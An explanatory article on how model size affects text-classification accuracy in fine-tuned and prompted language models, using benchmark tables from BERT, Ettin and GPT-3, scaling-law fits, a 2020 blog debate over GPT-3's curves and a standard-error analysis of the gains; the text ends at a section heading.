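# Model size and classification accuracy in prompted and fine-tuned language models

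## Two ways to turn a language model into a classifier

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Since about 2018, the usual starting point for a classifier has been a language model, which is a neural network trained on a large body of ordinary text to predict missing words. There are two main ways to turn such a model into a classifier. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples that people have labelled with the right class. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and adds a question about the class to the text, and the model's prediction of what comes next is taken as the answer.

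Both methods tend to work better in larger models. Fine-tuned models usually gain a little accuracy with each increase in size, while prompted models sometimes do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, then improve quickly.

### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which update each token's vector with information from the others. The model's parameters, or weights, determine what the layers do. They are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. BERT came in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters, while GPT-3,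 which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion.

Pretraining is the first round of training and by far the most expensive. It needs no human labels because the text contains the right answers. The training program hides a token, the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the program adjusts the weights so that the hidden token becomes more probable. The pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the hidden tokens.

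Language models differ in which tokens they can use to make a prediction. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Masking is necessary because a network that reads in both directions would otherwise have the token it must predict in its input. Models built this way are called encoders, or BERT-style models. Decoders, or GPT-style models, read from left to right, so each token's vector cannot draw on later tokens. They are pretrained to predict the next token, and can therefore generate text by repeatedly adding their prediction to the end and predicting again.

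### Fine-tuning

In a made-up example, a human labeller has marked the review *The plot drags, but the two leads are wonderful* as positive. The procedure of Devlin and colleagues puts a special marker token in front of the sentence and runs the whole sequence through the pretrained network. The marker's final vector, *h*, represents the sentence. In the smaller BERT, *h* has 768 numbers.

A new layer, the classification head, turns *h* into one probability per class:

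*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with one row per class, and *b* holds one extra number per class, so *Wh* + *b* gives each class a score. The original BERT formula has no *b*. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1.

This example of training uses invented numbers for a positive review. *W* starts out random, so the first scores are arbitrary, say 0.1 for positive and 0.3 for negative. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right class, here −ln 0.45, or 0.80. The training program computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After thousands of steps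 on many reviews, the scores for this one might be 2.1 and −0.9, which give a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and a loss of 0.05.

The head is small. With two classes, *W* holds 1,536 weights, compared with the 110 million that come from pretraining. Fine-tuning updates all of these weights, which is necessary because, as Devlin and colleagues note, *h* is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. They went through each dataset three times in batches of 32 examples, which is about 6,300 updates for a set of 67,000 labelled film-review sentences. Each of their fine-tuning runs takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. The tester then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training. The resulting model is for one task, and the next task starts from a fresh copy of the pretrained weights.

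### Prompting

Prompting needs no head and makes no updates. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, break it into three steps. The tester puts the input into a template with a gap for the answer, compares how probable the model finds each permitted answer in the gap, and translates the winner back into a class. With a simple template the same review becomes:

> The plot drags, but the two leads are wonderful. Overall, the film was

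The tester has decided beforehand that "great" will stand for positive and "terrible" for negative. Words with this job are label words, the term in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020). If *T*(*x*) is the template filled with the input *x*, and *v*(*y*) is the label word for class *y*, the prediction is

*ŷ* = argmax over *y* of *P*(*v*(*y*) | *T*(*x*))

which is the class whose label word has the highest probability given the prompt. The weights that determine *P* stay fixed throughout.

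To use invented numbers again, suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.04 and "terrible" 0.01. The prediction is positive because "great" is the more probable label word. The comparison ignores the other 0.95, which goes to continuations that are not label words, such as "a", "very" and "not".

The tester can also put worked examples in front:

> Dull from start to finish. Overall, the film was terrible.
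>
> I laughed the whole way through. Overall, the film was great.
>
> The plot drags, but the two leads are wonderful. Overall, the film was

With the examples in the prompt, "great" might get 0.60 and "terrible" 0.25. Unlike fine-tuning, this leaves the model's weights unchanged. The examples are only more text before the gap, and the next prompt starts from the same weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the report on GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) distinguish zero-shot prompting, which gives an instruction but no worked examples, from one-shot and few-shot prompting. Few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token context window.

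For two-class tasks, Brown and colleagues chose meaningful label words, such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. When the options were several tokens long, they usually compared the likelihood per token so that short answers would have no advantage. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* automates the choice of label words. For each class, it searches for words that already have a high probability under the pretrained model in the gap across that class's training examples.

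### What the text of a prompt has to convey

A fine-tuned classifier with two outputs can only choose between two classes, and it has learned what they mean from thousands of labelled examples. A prompted model must infer from the text alone that the task is sentiment classification, that the next word should be a verdict rather than the start of a longer sentence, and which verdicts are allowed. Only then can it predict whether the reviewer liked the film. In the zero-shot illustration above, the label words share only 5% of the probability, so factors other than the reviewer's opinion can change the classification by making one label word more likely than the other.

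Brown and colleagues remark that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard" even for people, because someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know what format to use. They describe the same problem in LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. A zero-shot prompt doesn't specify that the answer is always a single final word, so the model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Worked examples with a visible blank at the end can show that only one final word is needed.

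Updating the weights makes much of this unnecessary. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned a BERT-style model that answered through a prompt, and in one condition replaced label words like "yes" and "no" with random first names. With very few training examples, the replacement removed much of the prompt's benefit, but with more examples the model learned what the names stood for. A model with fixed weights could learn this only from worked examples in its prompt.

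### The benchmarks and their chance levels

Three collections of test questions are common in this field. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) contains nine English tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Seven tasks have two classes, one has three, and one requires a similarity score, so guessing gives about 50% on most of them and 33% on the three-class task. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) contains eight harder tasks, including answering yes/no questions about a passage and choosing the likelier cause of an event. Many of these also have two options, so chance is 50%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Each question has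 four options, so chance is 25%.

Chance level is the accuracy of guessing. In a two-class task where one class is more common, 50% is too low a baseline, because always guessing the more common class is right more than half the time. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues scored a rule that always gives the most frequent answer, whatever the text. It gets 50.0% on choosing causes and effects, 62.3% on the yes/no questions and 65.1% on deciding whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. A model that scores 62% on the yes/no questions may therefore not be using the text at all.

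The benchmarks also suit different methods. GLUE and SuperGLUE come with training sets, some with hundreds of thousands of examples. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU for zero-shot and few-shot use, and set aside five worked examples per subject. Their prompts end in "Answer:", and the prediction is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D gets the highest probability. The letter is only a label, so the model also has to match it to the right option in the prompt. Comparing a fine-tuning curve from GLUE with a prompting curve from MMLU therefore means comparing different tests as well as different methods.

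### Architecture and method are separate choices

BERT-style and GPT-style models have each been used with both fine-tuning and prompting. "BERT" is often shorthand for fine-tuning and "GPT" for prompting because that is how most people use them.

The first GPT was a fine-tuned model. Devlin and colleagues built the smaller version of BERT to match it in size, and after fine-tuning, BERT averaged 79.6 on GLUE and GPT averaged 75.1. The models' pretraining also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reading direction alone. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) isolated reading direction much more closely. They trained pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with nearly the same recipe, so each pair differed essentially only in reading direction and pretraining task. On MNLI, GLUE's three-class task, their encoder with 150 million parameters reached 89.2%, and their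 decoder with 400 million reached 88.2%. Encoders do seem to have a real advantage at classification, but here the encoder led a decoder more than twice its size by about a point, and both scored well above chance.

Prompting a BERT-style model is unusual. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, did this with DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The prompts either added masked tokens to the end of the text for the model to fill in, or were used to score each possible answer with some of its tokens masked. With one worked example, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, against 57.8 for a GPT-3 model of similar size. Some of that lead may come from pretraining, since DeBERTa's used more than three times the computation. DeBERTa scores more than 20 points higher after fine-tuning than with a prompt, which is a more informative comparison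 because it involves the same model.

Many practical comparisons vary the architecture, the model size and the use of labelled examples all at once. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned BERT and two of its relatives with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and finds that the small models match or beat the large ones. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) likewise compares fine-tuned BERT-style models with prompted GPT-style ones. These results are useful for choosing a product, but they do not show which of the three factors made the difference.

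Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) have the same problem in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, but one of their extra conditions helps to resolve it. They fine-tuned encoders of 100 to 125 million parameters and prompted decoders of 7 to 8 billion zero-shot, leaving out fine-tuned decoders because of the cost. On a set of veiled hate speech in Chinese, the best encoder reached 89.6% and the prompted decoder 72.8%. They also used the labelled examples to train a small classifier on the same decoder's internal vectors, keeping the decoder's weights fixed. This classifier reached 83.2%, closing more than half of the 17-point gap without any change of architecture. On a set of true and false statements, the prompted decoder beat the best encoder, 85.7% to 75.7%, and the classifier trained on the decoder's vectors reached 89.3%.

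## How fine-tuned models improve with size

Fine-tuned classifiers improve gradually as they grow, and each doubling in size tends to add less than the one before. The best evidence comes from Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders that Weller and colleagues trained on the same data. Its six sizes range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and all but the largest were pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

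To get GLUE scores, the team fine-tuned each encoder separately on each task. They tried 160 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, and reported the best result.

| Encoder size | GLUE average | Error (100 minus average) | Points gained per doubling | Error removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.2 | 20.8 | | |
| 32M | 83.5 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 22% |
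| 68M | 87.2 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 21% |
| 150M | 88.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 400M | 90.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 1B | 91.6 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 6% |

The last two columns adjust for the uneven steps between sizes. For example, going from 150 to 400 million parameters is 1.4 doublings, so a gain of 1.9 points is about 1.4 points per doubling. The average covers eight of GLUE's nine tasks, and two of those use correlations instead of accuracy, so the error column is only roughly an error rate.

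From 17 to 68 million parameters, the encoders gain about 4 points per doubling. From 150 million to 1 billion, they gain about 1.

Even the smallest encoder scores far above chance. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the 17-million-parameter encoder gets 79.5% and the 1-billion-parameter encoder gets 91.8%. Always choosing the most common class gets about 35%. The smallest encoder therefore achieves more than three quarters of the largest one's gain over this baseline, with about a sixtieth of the parameters.

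### How much of the slowdown is real

Part of the slowdown comes from the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. On SST-2, GLUE's film-review task, accuracy rises only 5.9 points, from 91.2% for the smallest Ettin encoder to 97.1% for the largest, but the number of mistakes per thousand sentences falls from 88 to 29.

From 17 to 68 million parameters, each doubling in size removes about 21% of the remaining error, compared with about 10% from 150 million to 1 billion. The benefit of a doubling therefore falls by half, rather than by three quarters as it does when measured in accuracy points. The highest achievable average is probably below 100, because some labels in any dataset are wrong or debatable. If it were 95 (an invented figure), each doubling would remove about 30% of the remaining distance in the lower range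 and 19% in the upper one.

The rate of improvement also depends on how parameters are counted, and it is much closer to steady when the embedding table is left out. This table stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest Ettin model it takes up 12.9 million of the 16.8 million parameters, leaving 3.9 million for the layers that process the text, while in the largest model it is only 9% of the total. Growing from 17 to 68 million parameters therefore makes the whole model four times as large but its layers eleven times as large. Per doubling of the layers alone, the gain is 2.3 points in the lower range and 0.9 in the upper one, and the share of error removed is 13% and 9%.

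The results at 1 billion parameters probably understate what an encoder of that size could do. Weller and colleagues ran short of computing time and trained the largest pair on only a third of the data. They also kept the 28 layers of the 400-million-parameter pair and made them wider. Adding layers seems to be a better use of parameters than widening them, at least in small models. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, pretrained 24 BERT models of 4 to 110 million parameters. On SST-2, their model with six layers and 35.4 million parameters did far better than a wider one with two layers and 39.2 million.

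Turc and colleagues also trained the same 24 architectures without pretraining, and these improved much less with additional parameters. How much fine-tuned models improve with size therefore depends heavily on pretraining. Improvements in pretraining can matter more than size. In tests by Weller and colleagues, BERT-large, with 335 million parameters, averages 85.2 on GLUE, 2 points below the Ettin encoder with 68 million.

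### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

If every doubling removed the same share of the error, the error *E* of a model with *N* parameters would follow a power law:

*E* = *a* × *N*^(−*k*)

Here *a* and *k* are constants for a given task. Doubling *N* multiplies the error by 2^(−*k*), so a larger *k* means faster improvement.

Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, tested how well this formula describes fine-tuned encoders. They pretrained models with one to eight layers and 12,000 to 6.3 million non-embedding parameters, then fine-tuned them on nine tasks. On MNLI, the best fit had a *k* of 0.07, so doubling the model's size removes about 5% of the errors. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, *k* was 0.14, so doubling the size removes about 9%.

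They then used the fitted curves to predict the scores of a model with 85 million parameters, about 14 times as many as the largest model in the fit. The prediction was 90.5% for SST-2, where the model actually scored 90.6%, and 76.9% for MNLI, where it scored 79.0%. On tasks like these, someone who has fine-tuned a few small models can make a good guess at how a much larger one will score.

### Decoders improve gradually too

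Most fine-tuned classifiers are encoders, so their gradual improvement with size could come from the architecture rather than from fine-tuning. Weller and colleagues also fine-tuned their decoders on MNLI, which separates the two effects.

| Size | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder retrained as encoder | Encoder retrained as decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
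| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

Fine-tuned encoders and decoders both gain 12.3 points between the smallest and largest size, and neither has a flat stretch at the start. If prompted decoders improve differently with size, their architecture alone can't explain the difference.

The encoders consistently lead the decoders by 2 to 4 points. From 68 million parameters upwards, each encoder beats the decoder one size larger, so on this task choosing an encoder improves accuracy more than doubling the model's size does.

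The last two columns show the results of trying to convert each kind of model into the other. After normal pretraining, the team trained the decoders on up to 50 billion more tokens to predict masked words using attention in both directions, and trained the encoders to predict the next token. Conversion barely helped the small decoders and made the two largest slightly worse. The converted encoders lost some accuracy but still beat the original decoders at every size.

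*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It compared an encoder and a decoder, each with 610 million parameters and pretrained on 100 billion tokens. When both were fine-tuned on SST-2, MNLI and a duplicate-question task, the encoder averaged 87.0% and the decoder 83.6%. When both were first trained on masked words for about 52 billion more tokens, the decoder averaged 88.4% and the encoder 87.5%.

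Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the small amount of pretraining data. A decoder learns from predicting every token, while an encoder learns only from the masked ones, so a decoder improves faster when text is limited. The intermediate results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues partly support this. After 2,000 training steps, their decoder scored 73.6% and their encoder 68.2%. But the encoder was ahead by step 10,000, and the conversion began only after step 42,000, so the decoder's fast start doesn't obviously explain why the converted decoder ended up ahead.

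The length of the conversion may matter more. Most Ettin models were converted with 2.5% as many tokens as were used for pretraining, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about half as many. When they stopped the conversion after 2,000 steps, about 5% of the length of pretraining, their converted decoder was still behind, at 85.4% to 87.1%. The two studies are therefore compatible if a decoder needs a long conversion to catch up. Neither group tested a long conversion of a decoder pretrained on trillions of tokens, the case that matters most for current models.

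Their unconverted decoders were an exception to the gradual improvement with size, averaging 82.8%, 83.6% and 82.7% at 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters. The likely cause is the fine-tuning procedure, which switched every model to reading in both directions, something the decoders had never done in pretraining, and stopped after at most 1,000 updates. Their encoders, which had always read in both directions, rose from 84.9% to 87.0% and 88.2%.

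### Tasks where small fine-tuned models stay near the baseline

Two of the eight tasks in the Ettin results account for 55% of the total gain between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, the score rises from 43.9 to 74.4. On RTE, a two-class relative of MNLI with only about 2,500 training examples, accuracy rises from 69.0% to 93.1%. On the other six tasks, the encoders gain an average of about 2.4 points per doubling in size between 17 and 68 million parameters, and 0.6 between 150 million and 1 billion. These averages are a better guide to an ordinary classification task with plenty of labelled data.

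Smaller models show clearer exceptions. Google's *BERT Miniatures*, the page for the models of Turc and colleagues, lists GLUE test scores for four of them:

| Model | Parameters | CoLA | RTE | MRPC | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (most common class) | | 0 | about 50 | about 68 | about 35 |
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4M | 0.0 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| BERT-Mini | 11.3M | 0.0 | 57.9 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
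| BERT-Small | 29.1M | 27.8 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| BERT-Medium | 41.7M | 38.0 | 62.2 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely the predictions follow the true labels:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct "acceptable" and "unacceptable" predictions, and *FP* and *FN* are the corresponding numbers of wrong predictions. The result is multiplied by 100 in the table, so perfect predictions score 100 and predictions unrelated to the labels score 0. A model that always gives the same answer also scores 0 by convention. The two smallest models score 0.0 and the next one scores 27.8, so CoLA has a size threshold even with fine-tuning.

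On MRPC, a paraphrase detection task with only 3,668 training examples, the smallest model also scores close to the baseline. On MNLI, which has about 390,000 examples, the smallest model is already 35 points above the baseline. On WNLI, the small pronoun task that the Ettin average leaves out, all four models score 62.3%, so they probably gave almost identical answers.

Ivgi and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models. On MRPC, only models with at least four layers did significantly better than chance. On BoolQ, the yes/no questions from SuperGLUE, most scores stayed close to the 62% baseline, and accuracy didn't rise consistently with size. Even the 85-million-parameter model reached only 71.5%. The power law fitted poorly on CoLA, MRPC and BoolQ, their three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples.

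Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a task's similarity to pretraining matters as well as the amount of labelled data. RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from exams, has almost 88,000 training examples, but its power law still fitted noticeably better when they left out the model with a single layer. It is easy to turn a film review into a sentence with a missing word, but much harder to do that with a long passage followed by a question and four options.

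### Thresholds that depend on the training procedure

An 11-million-parameter model can beat the baseline on CoLA, despite the threshold in Google's results. Weller and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-Mini, which is that size, and it scored 33.9. On MNLI, their score for it was only 2.4 points above Google's. Google trained for four passes through the data, and Weller and colleagues trained for up to twelve on CoLA. The two searches also covered different learning rates and batch sizes, so it isn't clear which of these changes raised the CoLA score.

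RTE accuracy also depends on the training procedure. Weller and colleagues started their RTE training from models they had already fine-tuned on MNLI, which covers nearly the same skill with far more examples. BERT-Mini got 67.1% this way, compared with 57.9% in Google's results. Some of that gain may come from the wider search for good settings, but labelled data from a related task can probably make up for a model's small size.

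Poor training settings hurt small models more than large ones. When Ivgi and colleagues fine-tuned every size with the settings usual for BERT, the small models fell short of their best scores, which made the curves look steeper than they were. On SQuAD 1.1, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, the power law explained 83% of the variation with these settings and 99.8% when the settings were chosen separately for each size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in research on scaling laws more generally. Small models are very sensitive to their training settings and become less so as they grow. Regular scaling appears in small models only after a much more extensive search for good settings than most researchers carry out.

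A fine-tuned model that scores at the baseline may therefore be badly tuned rather than too small. Bad tuning can't explain every case, though, because the MRPC threshold and the irregular BoolQ curve both appeared in experiments where Ivgi and colleagues tuned each size separately.

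## How prompted GPT-style models improve with size

Prompted models' average score over many tasks also improves gradually with size, but their results on individual tasks are much less regular. On some tasks accuracy rises steadily, on others it stays at chance across a wide range of sizes before rising, and on at least one it was still at chance at 175 billion parameters.

### The GPT-3 experiment

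Most of the early evidence comes from the experiment that produced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight decoders, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They then tested all eight on the same tasks with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. For SuperGLUE, a few-shot prompt contained 32 worked examples. The SuperGLUE averages were:

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
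|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 350M | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760M | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| 1.3B | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7B | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7B | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

Always giving the most common answer scores about 47 on average. The few-shot average starts just above that and rises at every step in model size but one. The last step, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, adds the most points, but it spans 3.75 doublings, while each of the other steps spans between 0.8 and 1.5. The few-shot average gains 2.5 points per doubling up to 13 billion parameters and 1.7 after that, so the gains slow with size, as they do with fine-tuning.

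The scores in the table come from SuperGLUE's development set, whose answers are public, unlike those of the test set. On the test set, the largest model averaged 71.8 with few-shot prompts. Fine-tuned BERT-large, which has about 1/500 as many parameters, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned model at the time averaged 89.0.

The zero-shot column is low partly because of a single task. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and all eight models scored 0 without worked examples. Random guessing would get about half the answers right, so the models probably gave answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept. At 175 billion parameters, WiC accounts for 6.9 points of the 15-point gap between the zero-shot and few-shot averages.

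Going from one worked example to 32 lowers the smallest model's score by 4.2 points and raises the largest model's by 4.3. Larger models therefore seem to benefit more from additional examples, though the effect is modest. Most of the improvement from worked examples comes from the first one.

### Individual tasks

Scores differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. These are the few-shot scores for seven tasks, alongside the score from always giving that task's most common answer. ANLI is not part of SuperGLUE, and its prompts contained 50 worked examples.

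| Parameters | COPA | BoolQ | CB | RTE | WSC | WiC | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 62 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 125M | 67.0 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 58.7 | 49.8 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| 350M | 64.0 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 48.4 | 60.6 | 55.0 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| 760M | 72.0 | 62.0 | 53.6 | 46.9 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 | 35.1 |
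| 1.3B | 77.0 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 50.9 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| 2.7B | 83.0 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 51.6 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| 6.7B | 83.0 | 70.0 | 60.7 | 49.5 | 67.3 | 53.1 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| 13B | 86.0 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 75.0 | 51.1 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.5 |
| 175B | 92.0 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 55.3 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |

Accuracy on COPA, where the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event, improves gradually with model size, with no size threshold in this range. Even the smallest model scores well above chance. The task is close to a decoder's pretraining task, since the model only has to compare the probabilities it assigns to two ordinary continuations of a sentence.

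RTE has the clearest threshold. In this task, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The six models up to 6.7 billion parameters all score close to 50%, the 13-billion-parameter model reaches 60.6%, and the largest reaches 72.9%. CB and ANLI are similar tasks with three classes. People wrote the ANLI questions to fool language models, over three rounds, each against stronger models. The seven smaller models score at chance on ANLI, and only the largest shows any sign of improvement, mainly in round 3.

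Accuracy on WiC looks flat as model size increases. On BoolQ, it appears to rise at 2.7 billion parameters, stay level up to 13 billion, and then rise again. On CB and the pronoun task WSC, accuracy goes up and down so much that any trend is hard to identify.

Brown and colleagues noticed that the weak results tended to come from tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as WiC and the entailment tasks. After fine-tuning, even the smallest Ettin decoder scores far above chance on MNLI, another entailment task, while prompted GPT-3 models hundreds of times larger score at chance on RTE. The decoder learned from many labelled examples during fine-tuning, so the contrast doesn't show how much it knew about entailment beforehand.

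### The dispute over what the curves meant

Within days of the GPT-3 paper, people disagreed about what these curves implied for larger models. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had written extensively about GPT-2, published a review called *GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper* and defended it in the comments, mainly against a commenter called dxu.

nostalgebraist sorted the few-shot curves into three groups. Some were mostly flat by 175 billion parameters, with a gap to fine-tuned models that seemed unlikely to close. These included WiC, ANLI, OpenBookQA (science questions), PIQA (questions about everyday physics) and most of the reading tests. BoolQ, CB and WSC were so noisy that the benefit of size could be large or close to zero. Only the third group, which included COPA and several tests of common sense and translation, looked encouraging. Since the pretraining loss fell smoothly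 all the way to 175 billion parameters, steady progress in predicting text evidently did not guarantee steady progress on each task.

dxu answered that a flat curve has two possible explanations. The architecture may be unsuited to the task, in which case more parameters will hardly help. Or the model may still be too small, and a larger one will improve suddenly, like water that freezes when it gets cold enough. dxu thought several tasks had already gone through such a phase change:

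- BoolQ, CB and round 3 of ANLI, each with a jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters.
- RTE and WSC, with noise up to about 2.7 billion parameters and regular improvement after that.
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where some questions have no answer, with a jump at 1.3 billion.
- Arithmetic and a word puzzle that involves removing extra symbols, with rapid improvement after 6.7 billion.

If accuracy on those tasks had risen sharply with model size, it might also do so on others where it still looked flat. BoolQ, CB, WSC and ANLI appear on both lists, so the lists reflect opposite readings of the same plots.

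nostalgebraist found the idea of phase changes plausible at first, then looked at the plots again and decided that they showed only the "non-monotonic bouncing around" of scores based on too few examples. The discussion of the plots stopped there, with neither side calculating how much bouncing around to expect.

They also disagreed about what prompting measures. nostalgebraist thought that even GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a real but noisy grasp of most of what these benchmarks test, and that fine-tuning was a good way to access it. On that view, a chance-level score with a prompt is weak evidence about what the model knows. dxu thought the scores were better evidence of the model's abilities, and so saw each rise from chance as a gain in general reasoning.

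The blogger Gwern, who had argued from the start that larger models would keep improving, wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the post *GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper* reflected the consensus in 2020. That doesn't quite fit the response to the post, since several of the most prominent comments under it defended GPT-3. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of its criticisms but admitted having assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice. Nostalgebraist was surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 for that use.

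### How much of the movement is sampling error

A test set is a sample of all the questions that could have been in it, so a model's score would differ somewhat on another sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

CB's development set has only 56 examples, so a score of 82.1% means 46 right answers. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 56), or 6.7 percentage points, so a model no better than a coin flip could easily score anywhere from 37% to 63%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 points for RTE, which has 277 examples, and 0.9 points for BoolQ, which has 3,270.

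The same method can test the jumps. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the step from 13 to 175 billion parameters, the few-shot results are:

| Task | Examples | Gain (points) | Standard error of gain | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CB | 56 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
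| RTE | 277 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| WSC | 104 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| WiC | 638 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| ANLI round 1 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| ANLI round 2 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| ANLI round 3 | 1,200 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

If there were only one comparison, a ratio above 2 would be fairly good evidence that the larger model is better. Because there are eight, one of the ratios has a good chance of exceeding 2 by luck, so about 2.7 is a safer minimum. The calculation treats the two models' mistakes as independent, but both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, so the true standard errors are likely to be a little smaller.

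Accuracy on BoolQ, RTE and round 3 of ANLI improves with model size by more than noise would explain, so nostalgebraist was wrong to dismiss these gains as noise. BoolQ is the clearest case because its test set is large enough that even a 3-point gain would be convincing.

CB has the largest gain in the table, but some of the weakest evidence for it. The 16-point gain comes from only nine more correct answers. The largest model scored 82.1% on the development set but 75.6% on the private test set, which has 250 examples, so the development score was probably somewhat high by chance. The test score is only 9.5 points above the 13-billion-parameter model's development score, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 points.

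The few-shot scores on WSC don't show dxu's regular improvement up to 175 billion parameters, since the two largest models have the same score. The 175-billion-parameter model is clearly better than the baseline, with 80.1% on the 146 private test examples. It is unclear at what size the improvement began. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scores 12.5 points below the 13-billion-parameter one, but with 104 examples that difference is only about two standard errors.

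The WiC results show why a second test set is useful. The largest model scored 55.3%, which is 2.7 standard errors above chance and looks like a small but real ability. On the private test set, the same model scored 49.4%.

### Real gains that aren't jumps

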